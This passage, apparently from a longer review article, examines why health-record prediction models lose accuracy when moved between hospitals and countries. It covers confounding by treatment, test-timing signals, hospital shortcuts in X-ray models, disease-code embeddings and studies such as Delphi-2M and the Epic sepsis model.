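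The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team considered them too risky to use on patients. The networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could inspect them to find out what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the team could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

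About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect this is because these patients may also receive earlier and more aggressive care.

Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is for. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, which the model estimates. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without hospital care. A doctor who followed the model would send patients with asthma home, without the treatment that had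 made them look low-risk.

A move to another health system could cause the same error. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care and 15% die on an ordinary ward. A model trained in a hospital that sends them all to intensive care will predict a 5% risk. In a hospital with few intensive care beds, where most of them stay on the ward, the true risk will be close to 15%. The relationship between asthma and death differs between the hospitals, even though the biology and the recording are the same. The prevalence correction would not help, because it changes every patient's odds by the same factor and the error affects only those with asthma. Removing asthma from the model would stop it from treating asthma as protective, but would not give the correct risk, because the source hospital has few records of patients with asthma who went without intensive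 care.

### What a test order reveals

The data also reflect doctors' decisions about which patients to test. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjustment for age, sex and race, simply having had a test, whatever its result, was associated with survival three years later for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were less likely to die.

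The study then compared test results with their timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved predictions of survival based on age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests (68%). It also predicted readmission within 30 days better than the result did for 56 of 70 tests.

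The white blood cell count shows how large the effect can be. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection or leukaemia, among other things. Yet patients with a normal count at 4 am had a lower survival rate than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm:

| Timing compared | Survival with a normal count at the first time | Survival with a low count at the second time | Survival with a high count at the second time |
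|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am and 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day and at least a year since the last count | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night, or a second one within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Patients tested at 4 am are also much more likely to be staying in hospital, which explains only part of the difference. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, each with one kind of test. In a model that also had the patient's diagnoses and drugs, timing would probably add less.

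### When such signals help and when they mislead

Within one hospital, the timing of a test can be valuable information because it reflects a doctor's examination and judgement, which may not appear elsewhere in the coded record. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) deliberately use this information in a model for intensive care patients with sepsis. The model's inputs include how often staff measure each value, how long ago they last did so and how many notes they write. Its AUC was 0.886 for predicting death after the first 72 hours.

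A warning system called CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour in a similar way. Nurses often notice a patient getting worse before the vital signs change, and they record their worries in comments that other staff rarely read. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains how CONCERN looks for signs of this worry in the record and shows them to the whole care team. Researchers have since evaluated CONCERN in a randomised trial at several sites.

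These signals are less reliable in another hospital, because they depend on local routine. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals commonly take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready when doctors visit the wards three to four hours later. A blood test at 4 am suggests an emergency in a hospital that normally takes blood at 7 am, but shows little more than that the patient is in hospital if every inpatient is tested at 4 am. A model trained in the first hospital would overestimate the risk of most inpatients in the second. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it.

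Care signals can also mislead in the health system where a model was trained. Researchers once attributed a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work showed that it came at least partly from more frequent testing of the sicker patients. Also, if a model raises an alarm because a doctor has just ordered urgent tests, that doctor learns nothing new from it. CONCERN, by contrast, is useful because it alerts colleagues who may not know that someone is worried about the patient.

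Deleting the input for test orders may not remove these signals from a model. Many datasets use a special number, such as −1 or 0, for a test that nobody performed, so the recorded value still shows whether a doctor ordered the test. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

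Shahin and colleagues prove that when doctors choose whom to test partly based on what they expect to find, no analysis of the records alone can fully separate the information in a result from the information in the decision to test. Separating them would require knowing what the untested patients' results would have been. This problem doesn't arise when every patient receives the test, because having it then reveals nothing about the patient.

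### The hospital as a shortcut

If patients in one hospital are much more likely to have a disease than patients in another, a model can improve its predictions just by recognising the hospital. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

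In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The ranking works because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia and the NIH about 80% of those without it.

A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even for the two training hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Training on both hospitals may have improved performance in Indiana, where networks trained on only one of them scored 0.756 and 0.725. But the Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

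To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to rely on which hospital an image came from, and this didn't help with images from Indiana.

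A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Another network identified without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Even a model trained on a single hospital's data can therefore learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

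The large difference in prevalence that created the shortcut came partly from sicker patients at Mount Sinai and partly from a looser definition of pneumonia there. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility.

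Newer image models have a related weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models pretrained on microscope images of tissue and found that the medical centre substantially influenced all of them.

Models that read codes could learn the same shortcut, since some codes exist only in one country's version of ICD-10. Recent work on records has found failures that fit this explanation but do not prove it. *FoMoH* (2025) used a code model pretrained at Stanford to represent patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. The model's predictions were consistently worse than those of the same kind of model pretrained at Columbia. Patients had an average of 118.4 distinct recorded events a year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford. An ordinary Columbia patient would have an unusually full record by Stanford's standards, and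 unusually full records often go with severe illness.

*When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a model that predicts blood pressure. Even when the model used only the 16 inputs available at both institutions, its predictions at the second institution were less accurate than simply predicting the average blood pressure for every patient. The paper concludes that the same measurements had different relationships with blood pressure in the two places, and suggests differences in patients, measurement and unrecorded circumstances as possible reasons.

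The way developers train these models may encourage such dependence. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) studied models that learn by predicting the next event in a patient's record, using intensive care data from three American health systems. The next event may be a change in the patient's condition, but it may also be a routine test or a form that staff always fill in at that point. Learning to predict any of these improves a model's training score, and the paper suggests training objectives that focus on the patient's state of health.

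A stricter test for a code model would copy the X-ray experiment. Researchers would train versions of the model on combined records from two health systems, varying the difference in outcome rates between the systems while keeping the overall rate constant, and test each version in a third system. If a larger difference raised accuracy in the first two systems but lowered it in the third, the model would be relying on which system the records came from.

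## Do models trained in different countries learn different links between diseases?

A code model learns which diagnoses tend to occur in the same patients and uses these links to make predictions. Some links have the same cause in every country, as when diabetes damages the eyes. Others depend on which patients get into the records and which of their illnesses staff write down. If countries differ in either, a model trained in one could learn links that don't hold in another.

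### From counts to embeddings

The simplest embeddings come straight from counts, which makes it easy to follow how a health system affects them. The first step is to count how many patients have each pair of diagnoses. A large count does not show that two diagnoses are related, because two common diseases will often occur together by chance. Researchers therefore compare it with the number they would expect if the diagnoses were unrelated:

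expected number with both = number with A × number with B ÷ total number of patients

The observed number divided by the expected number is 1 if the diagnoses are unrelated, above 1 if they occur together more often than chance would produce, and below 1 if they do so less often. The logarithm of this ratio is zero in the first case, positive in the second and negative in the third.

The result is a large table with a row and a column for every code. One common method sets the negative values to zero and compresses each row into an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. It chooses the embeddings so that together they reproduce the table as closely as possible.

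GloVe, a method first developed for words, reaches a similar result by another route. It gives each code i two lists of numbers, w(i) and v(i), and two single numbers, a(i) and b(i). It then adjusts all of them to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ f(X(i,j)) × [w(i)·v(j) + a(i) + b(j) − log X(i,j)]²

X(i,j) is the number of patients with both codes. w(i)·v(j) is the product of the first numbers in the two lists, plus the product of the second numbers, and so on. The weight f reduces the influence of rare pairs, whose counts are unreliable, and stops very common pairs from dominating. The single numbers a(i) and b(j) can account for how common each code is. When they do, w(i)·v(j) is roughly the logarithm of the observed number of patients divided by the expected number.

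### How admission to hospital can reverse a link

Take an invented population of 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 go into hospital. Everyone who develops sepsis is among them.

| | All 100,000 people | The 10,000 in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both, expected if unrelated | 300 | 500 |
| Both, observed | 450 | 450 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.5 | 0.9 |
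| Logarithm of this ratio | 0.4 | −0.1 |

In the whole population, people with hypertension are almost twice as likely to get sepsis as people without it (1.5% against 0.8%). Among hospital patients, they are less likely to have it (9% against 11%). The biology is the same in both comparisons, and both include the same 450 people with both conditions. The link reverses because hypertension also leads to hospital admission for other reasons, such as heart attacks and strokes, so the wards contain many people with hypertension and no sepsis. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias.

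GloVe would fit the same value in both cases, log 450, or about 6.1. How common the two codes are accounts for 5.7 of this (log 300) in the whole population and 6.2 (log 500) in hospital, which leaves the embeddings to account for 0.4 in the whole population and −0.1 in hospital. A country whose database covers general practices as well as hospitals would get the 0.4, and a country with only a hospital register would get the −0.1.

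A code's embedding depends on its links with all other codes, so one reversed link would not change it much. But many diseases increase the chance of going into hospital, and restricting the records to hospital patients distorts the links among all those diseases.

### Early embeddings from British records

In *Application of Clinical Concept Embeddings for Heart Failure Prediction* (2018), Denaxas, Stenetorp and colleagues applied GloVe to about 2.8 million hospital stays by participants in UK Biobank, which follows some 500,000 British volunteers. In the resulting embeddings, the codes closest to heart failure were chronic ischaemic heart disease, atrial fibrillation and "abnormalities in breathing". Breathlessness is a symptom of heart failure, so the breathing code is probably close partly because doctors record the symptom first and its cause later.

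A model using these embeddings predicted heart failure with an AUC of 0.697, compared with 0.743 in a similar American study. Denaxas and colleagues took the broadly similar results as a sign that embeddings are "insensitive to source variations". But each team had trained its embeddings on its own country's records, so the comparison shows that the method works in both countries, and it could do so even if it learned different links in each.

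The links a model learns between diseases depend on the method as well as the data, which makes them hard to compare across countries. Ayala Solares, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning in Electronic Health Records through Clinical Concept Embedding*, trained five kinds of embedding on the same 3.1 million British patients. The code closest to hypertension was a disorder of blood fats in one, hypertensive heart disease in two others and a form of arthrosis in the fourth. In the fifth, a transformer called BEHRT, it was deliberate self-poisoning with sedatives and similar drugs, followed by Down syndrome. Yet BEHRT's embeddings gave the best average precision when used to predict hypertension. Strange neighbours are therefore weak evidence that an embedding is bad or that it was trained on another country's data.

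### KEEP and the explanation by country

*KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap between embeddings trained on British records and language models trained elsewhere, and attributes it to the health systems that supplied the data.

KEEP, their own method, has two stages. The first, node2vec, uses no patient data. It takes random walks through a hierarchy of diseases, in which type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, and gives similar embeddings to diseases that appear on the same walks. The second stage applies GloVe to UK Biobank records, with a penalty for moving each embedding away from its starting position. The embeddings of codes with plenty of data move to fit the counts in the British records, while those of rare codes stay close to where they started.

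The team then measured how well various embeddings matched the British records. For each code, they took the ten most similar codes and 150 random ones, and calculated the correlation between similarity and the number of patients with both codes.

| Embedding | Built from | Correlation with UK co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Disease hierarchy and UK records | 0.62 |
| GloVe | UK records | 0.57 |
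| Cui2Vec | UK records | 0.55 |
| node2vec | Disease hierarchy | 0.46 |
| Graph attention network | Disease hierarchy and UK records | 0.31 |
| BioGPT | Biomedical literature | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ClinBERT | Chinese health records | 0.18 (0.21) |
| BioClinBERT | Biomedical literature and American intensive care notes | 0.13 (0.15) |

The figures in brackets are for versions in which the team added the names of broader disease categories to each code's description.

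Elhussein and colleagues suggest that the language models scored low because they were trained on American intensive care and Chinese health data, which reflect different clinical practices, coding and patients. Several scores are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Node2vec used no patient records from any country and still scored higher than every language model. BioGPT was trained on research literature, so American or Chinese patient records can't explain its low score. Adding the broader categories raised that score from 0.25 to 0.36 without adding any information about British patients. The graph attention network used British co-occurrence counts but scored only 0.31.

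The test also favoured the embeddings trained on British records, because the team scored them on the same counts they had been fitted to. The language models instead turned each code's description, such as "type 2 diabetes mellitus", into a list of numbers. Such embeddings can help a model handle unfamiliar codes, but their similarities depend partly on wording, and nobody had trained these models to learn which diseases occur in the same patient. The score also used the raw number of patients with both diseases, which tends to be high for any two common diseases, and a description gives little indication of how common a disease is among British volunteers.

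Country may explain part of the gap, but these results can't show how much. A closer match with British records also didn't reliably lead to better predictions. The team trained prediction models on each set of embeddings and compared their AUPRC, a measure of ranking that depends on how common the outcome is. Higher scores are better. BioGPT's embeddings scored 0.60 and GloVe's 0.54 for predicting complications of type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank. BioGPT's embeddings were about ten times as long, which may have helped, but they contained nothing from British patients. The prediction model could learn the relevant British patterns from its own training data.

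The team also tested the models on emergency patients from the Boston hospital whose intensive care notes BioClinBERT was trained on. If the origin of the training data mattered a lot, BioClinBERT should have done better than BioGPT there. For predicting a return within 30 days, BioClinBERT scored 0.073 and BioGPT scored 0.079, a difference within the margin of error.

### An experiment that would isolate the country

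To measure the effect of the country, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. They could take equal numbers of British and American patients, of similar ages and from the same kinds of care, and convert their records to one list of codes. They would set aside a fifth of the patients in each country, train the same method separately on the rest, and test both embeddings on the patients set aside in each country. The score should use observed over expected numbers, so that an embedding can't score well just by reflecting which diseases are common.

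If the British embeddings fitted new British patients better than the American embeddings did, and the reverse held for new American patients, the likely reason would be where the records came from. The researchers would also need to measure how much two embeddings differ by chance, which they could do by training one on each half of the British data. Comparing two British regions would show whether countries differ more than places within a country do.

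Even a clear difference would not show what caused it. Repeating the experiment with hospital records only, and then with general practice records added, would show how much of the difference depends on the care setting.

### Seven health systems in the United States and France

Zhou, Tong and colleagues came close to running the training half of this experiment in *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025). They used the same counting method at six American health systems and Bordeaux University Hospital, counting codes that appeared within 30 days of each other. Each site's embeddings largely preserved the known relationships between its own codes but did not capture relationships between codes from different sites.

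This failure doesn't show that diseases are linked differently in Bordeaux, because the overall orientation of the lists is arbitrary when two sites train embeddings separately. Suppose diabetes is (0.9, 0.1) in Boston and (−0.1, 0.9) in Bordeaux. The two lists look unrelated, but if every other code in Bordeaux is also rotated by 90 degrees, the similarities between codes are the same as in Boston.

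The team's solution, GAME, brings the seven sets of embeddings into one space. It combines them with medical hierarchies and code descriptions, and its training penalises any difference between the embeddings of the same code at different sites. GAME detected related pairs of codes with an AUC of 0.914. The method is useful for combining data, but it can't show whether the links were alike to begin with, because the training makes them more alike.

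The original embeddings could provide a better test. Although 78% of Bordeaux's codes are local, it shares 1,656 diagnosis categories with the other sites or with the common list they use. Researchers could calculate the similarity of every pair of shared diagnoses within each site, then compare the results to see whether Bordeaux differs from the American sites more than they differ from each other. Rotating all of a site's embeddings together would not affect the comparison.

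Zhou and colleagues found differences between the American sites when they used GAME to divide patients with Alzheimer's disease into two groups at three of them. One group at each site had a higher risk of entering a nursing home, but that group's median time to entry ranged from 37 months in Pittsburgh to 94 months at Duke. The faster-declining patients had more often received Alzheimer's drugs before their diagnosis in Pittsburgh and at Duke, but not at Mass General Brigham in Boston, possibly because clinical or coding practice differed. Models trained at different hospitals in the same country could therefore learn different links between a drug and decline.

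### Delphi-2M moves from Britain to Denmark

A more practical test is to move a whole model to another country. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this with Delphi-2M in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They built the model by adapting GPT-2, an early language model, to read diagnoses instead of words.

The model receives three-character ICD-10 codes, each with the person's age when they first received it, as well as their sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use. From these it calculates a rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. The probability that a particular diagnosis comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, and the average wait until the next event is 1 divided by that sum. If a person could get only two diseases, with rates of 0.08 and 0.02 a year, the first would have an 80% chance of coming next, and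 the average wait would be ten years.

The team trained the model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants. In Britain, they used records up to July 2020 to predict new diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022, and the mean AUC across diseases was 0.69. They then applied the model, without retraining, to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, using records up to the start of 2016 to predict diagnoses in 2017. The mean AUC was 0.67. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain also tended to be easier to predict in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76.

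This is the best evidence here that links learned in one country can work in another. If diagnoses followed each other very differently in Denmark, the model's ranking of patients should have been much worse there. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that such models are largely applicable across national health systems.

The difference of 0.02 doesn't isolate the effect of changing country. The team made the two countries' data more alike by removing Danish codes that did not occur in UK Biobank and by using three-character codes, which avoid much of the variation between national versions of ICD-10. But the Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or alcohol, and the diagnoses came from a hospital register, while UK Biobank also has records from general practice and participants' own reports. These gaps could have lowered the AUC in Denmark even if diseases were linked in the same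 way in both countries. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration.

### The links that came from missing records

Delphi-2M also learned links that reflect how UK Biobank assembled its data. UK Biobank combined several sources, but not every source covered every participant and period. Someone without hospital data will appear to have none of the diseases that only hospitals record.

This can create a link between unrelated diseases. Suppose two diseases each affect 10% of 100,000 people, independently of each other, and only hospitals record them. If hospital data are available for half of these people, the database will contain 5,000 people with each disease and 500 with both. The number expected by chance is 5,000 × 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 250, so the diseases appear together twice as often as expected. This happens only because the same people are missing from both counts.

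For diagnoses found only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had other hospital records. It predicted a rate eight times higher for septicaemia, a form of sepsis for which 93% of diagnoses came from hospitals. Some of this difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker than people who haven't. Shmatko and colleagues say that some of the associations may reflect true disease patterns, but attribute others to the incomplete data.

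These links may lower the Danish AUC only slightly. Every diagnosis in the Danish register came from a hospital, so the model may have raised the predicted rates for most people with a medical history. That would make many rates too high but change the ranking of those people much less. In a country where some patients have hospital data and others don't, for reasons unrelated to their health, the same links could also make the ranking less accurate.

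The developers prevented another such link before training. Participants joined UK Biobank between the ages of about 40 and 70, and none could have died before joining. Staff recorded smoking, alcohol use and weight when participants joined, so a model could have learned that answering a question about smoking makes death possible. The developers moved these entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. This broke the connection but probably also weakened the true effect of smoking in the model.

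### Similar disease clusters in Austria and Denmark

Another approach is to find patterns separately in two countries and compare them. *Generalizing Multimorbidity Models Across Countries* (Einsiedler, Ledebur and colleagues, 2025) did this with hospital records from 5.1 million Austrians and 3.2 million Danes. All had at least one hospital diagnosis between 2003 and 2014, after several years without any.

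Austria and Denmark use hospitals differently. Austria had 735 hospital beds per 100,000 people in 2015 and Denmark had 248, and Danes usually need a general practitioner's referral to see a specialist. Hospitals recorded hypertension in 14.2% of the Austrian group and 6.8% of the Danish group. Adjusting for age and sex reduced most of the differences in recorded diagnoses, but substantial differences remained. National statistics show similar levels of disease in the two countries, so the team suspects that Danish doctors diagnose more of these conditions outside hospital.

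For each person and year, the team listed every type of disease the person had been diagnosed with by then. An algorithm then divided these lists into 132 clusters, each defined by the diseases its members must have and those they must not have. The team did this separately in each country and then sorted the Danish data by both sets of rules.

The two ways of sorting the Danes agreed closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.998, where 1 means perfect agreement. The index measures how often both sets of rules treat a pair of observations the same way, either putting them together or keeping them apart, with a correction for chance. But 71.8% of the Danish observations were of people with no diagnosis yet, and both sets of rules put all of these in one cluster by definition. About 92% of all pairs include at least one of these observations, so the two sets of rules are bound to agree on those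 pairs.

A second measure, normalised mutual information, also has a maximum of 1 and was 0.88. For comparison, the team repeated an earlier clustering of the Austrian data and got 0.995 on this measure and 0.999 on the Rand index. The Rand index is therefore almost the same whether the analysis is repeated in one country or moved to another, while normalised mutual information is lower when the country changes.

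Agreement is most informative when measured without the people who had no diagnosis. Of the remaining observations, 85.7% fell into the Austrian cluster that best matched their Danish one. This is still strong agreement, but some of it is easy to achieve. The Danes had an average of only 1.28 diagnoses each, and two of the largest Danish clusters each required only one condition, joint disease in one and cancer in the other. Grouping people who share a single disease is weak evidence of how diseases are linked.

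The sequences of diseases provide better evidence on that. In both countries, the most common longer path to diabetes began with hypertension, and patients with one type of heart disease often went on to develop another. Agreement was weakest for some less obvious combinations. Danish patients in the metabolic disorder cluster were spread across Austrian clusters for kidney, intestinal and stress-related conditions. Two Danish clusters that combined lung disease with pneumonia and excluded hypertension had no close Austrian match. Einsiedler and colleagues suggest that Austrian hospitals may admit patients more readily and record more diagnoses per stay.

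Models thus seem to learn the same strong, well-known links even when countries use hospitals very differently, but this may not be true of weaker links. Both countries are rich and have comprehensive health records, so the results might be different in a country where many people never see a doctor.

### A Delphi-style model trained in Boston

In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nearly the same design as Delphi-2M on 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a group of 11 hospitals and many clinics. They trained it from scratch, so the study did not test whether the links Delphi-2M learned between diseases hold in America.

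The model predicted a patient's next diagnosis with a median AUC of 0.871 across 896 diseases, compared with an average of about 0.76 for Delphi-2M in Britain. Its advantage shrank quickly as it predicted further ahead. The median AUC was 0.767 at one year and 0.706 at three years, while Delphi-2M still averaged 0.70 at ten years.

The records themselves may explain much of this. The next diagnosis in Boston typically came 42 days later, so it may often have belonged to the same illness or round of tests. The records also miss care that patients received elsewhere, which matters more over several years. When the team added repeat diagnoses to the input, these made up 77% of the diagnosis entries, and about half came within 30 days of the previous entry for the same disease. The extra entries reduced the AUC for predicting the next new disease from 0.871 to 0.857.

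In a test closer to the Danish one, the team used records up to the end of 2022 to predict new diagnoses in 2024. The median AUC was 0.713, not far from Delphi-2M's mean of 0.69 in Britain. Zhu and colleagues warn that differences between the populations complicate any direct comparison with Delphi-2M. Similar scores also don't show that the models learned similar links, since each could rely on patterns found only in its own records.

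Delphi-2M and DT-Transformer have the same number of layers and about 2.2 million parameters each, and both use three-character diagnosis codes. Researchers could therefore run Delphi-2M on the Boston patients and DT-Transformer on the UK Biobank participants, using only the diagnoses that both models cover. Comparing each model with the locally trained one on the same patients would show how much accuracy depends on training on local records.

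## How much accuracy do record-based prediction models lose in a new system?

Researchers can measure the loss by comparing a model's accuracy in the new system with its accuracy in the system where it was trained, as in the Danish test of Delphi-2M. They can also compare the model with one trained in the new system, testing both on the same patients there. The second comparison is usually fairer, because an outcome may be harder to predict in one place than in another.

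Averages over many studies often can't show how much accuracy a model loses in a new system. In March 2026, Chen, Li and Lin published a review in *PLOS Digital Health* of 171 studies of medical AI already approved or in clinical use. According to a newsletter by zachevans, the models were right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where their developers had built them, compared with 77.3% for clinicians. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The newsletter calls the 8.8-point difference between the models' two averages a drop in accuracy, but the averages may come from different models, diseases and patients because the review grouped its studies by where the tests took place. To measure a loss, researchers need to test the same model in both places.

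### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplied the readmission model tested in Lucerne, also sells a model that warns staff about sepsis. It built the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three American health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital without retraining it. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63 and its calibration was poor. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

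It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the change of hospital. The team calculated the AUC of 0.63 by treating each stay as one case and using the highest score before sepsis began. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within a set number of hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, much closer to Epic's range. The evaluation method can therefore affect a model's measured accuracy as much as the change of hospital does. Either way, a hospital that relied on the alerts would have missed most of its sepsis patients.

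The model's performance also varied across nine hospitals in a single American network. It tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023). In 2022 Epic revised the model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Results from a locally trained version do not measure how well the original model transfers.

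### How a correct model can have a lower AUC

A lower AUC does not by itself show that the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed. Take an invented model that predicts dementia from age alone. It gives a 60-year-old a risk of 1%, a 70-year-old 4% and an 80-year-old 10%, and these are exactly the true risks in two databases:

| | Aged 60 | Aged 70 | Aged 80 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
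| First database | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Second database | 2,700 | 300 | 0 | 0.61 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both databases, but the patients in the second are closer in age. If we pick one person who develops dementia and one who does not, they are the same age about two thirds of the time in the second database, compared with a third in the first. The model gives people of the same age the same risk, so it can't rank them.

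*Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested models in eleven databases from the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan. The dementia models, designed for people aged 55 to 84, consistently did badly in a database of American employees and their families. Nobody in that database's study group was over 65, so the models could make little use of age.

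AUPRC is even harder to compare between health systems. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the outcome's prevalence, which is 0.20 if the outcome affects 20% of patients and 0.05 if it affects 5%. A model's AUPRC can therefore fall sharply just because the outcome is rarer in the target system.

Other causes are missing inputs, a different definition of the outcome, and chance. The model may also have learned accidental patterns in a small training sample, which would fail on new patients in any health system. The AUC can also stay steady when something has changed, as the invented example of two coding rules showed.

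### Models used without retraining

John and colleagues converted all eleven databases to OMOP, a common data model, then trained models in six of them and tested each model, unchanged, in the other databases. The models predicted dementia within five years, lung cancer within three, and bipolar disorder within one year of a diagnosis of major depression. Their inputs were age, sex, the Charlson index, and whether the patient had received each diagnosis and drug in the previous year.

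The team compared two kinds of deep neural network with two simpler methods: logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. All four methods did about equally well on new patients from the database used for training. In other databases, the simpler methods ranked significantly higher on AUC.

The difference came from models trained on the four smaller databases. When the training data came from the two largest, all four methods transferred about equally well. Deep networks have many more numbers to fit, so they are more likely to learn accidental patterns from a small dataset. For example, one network trained at a South Korean hospital with only 41 lung cancer cases had an AUC of 0.85 for the disease there but did not do well elsewhere. The study left out the order of each patient's diagnoses, which some deep networks can use, so it may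 understate how well they can perform.

All the methods produced models that were well calibrated in the database they were trained on and less well calibrated in others, especially for dementia. Across the training databases, the share of people diagnosed with dementia ranged from 1.1% in South Korea to 4.8% in a set of American insurance claims. John and colleagues attribute the poorer calibration to demographic differences between the databases, since age strongly influences the predictions. Many models that could hardly rank patients by risk were still well calibrated, which is easy to achieve for a rare disease. If 0.1% of people get lung cancer, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.1% is well calibrated but can't identify who is at higher risk.

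Age can also make a model look more transferable than it is. Older people get more disease in every country, so a model could keep much of its AUC abroad even if everything it had learned about diagnoses were wrong there. Detrois, Hartonen and colleagues therefore removed the effects of age and sex from the risk scores in *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* (2025). These scores predicted 13 diseases in 845,929 people from Finland, Estonia and the UK.

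Each score is a weighted sum of a person's past diagnoses. The team ignored diagnoses from the two years before the prediction period, so the scores were less likely to rely on early signs of the disease they were predicting. They tested the Estonian and British scores in Finland, and the Estonian scores in the UK, without retraining.

Most of the scores still predicted the disease, but most did so significantly less well than locally trained scores. However, in both Finland and the UK, the foreign scores for hip osteoarthritis improved predictions about as much as local scores did. The Estonian scores for knee osteoarthritis, atrial fibrillation, gout and prostate cancer also matched local scores in the UK. The prostate cancer result means little because scores for that disease were weak everywhere.

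The scores transferred surprisingly well given how different the records were. Of the 234 types of diagnosis that affected 1% or more of people in at least one of the three countries, only 48 were that common in all three. A third of the 234 were common only in Estonia, the one country whose data included general practice records.

The likely explanation is that different diagnoses can reflect the same underlying problem. In the depression models, the most important pain-related diagnoses were disc disorders and migraine in Finland, back pain in the UK, and nerve disorders and headaches in Estonia. The method spreads its weights over several related diagnoses, so a score can still work when one of them is missing. In Finland, removing any one of the most important diagnoses usually made little difference.

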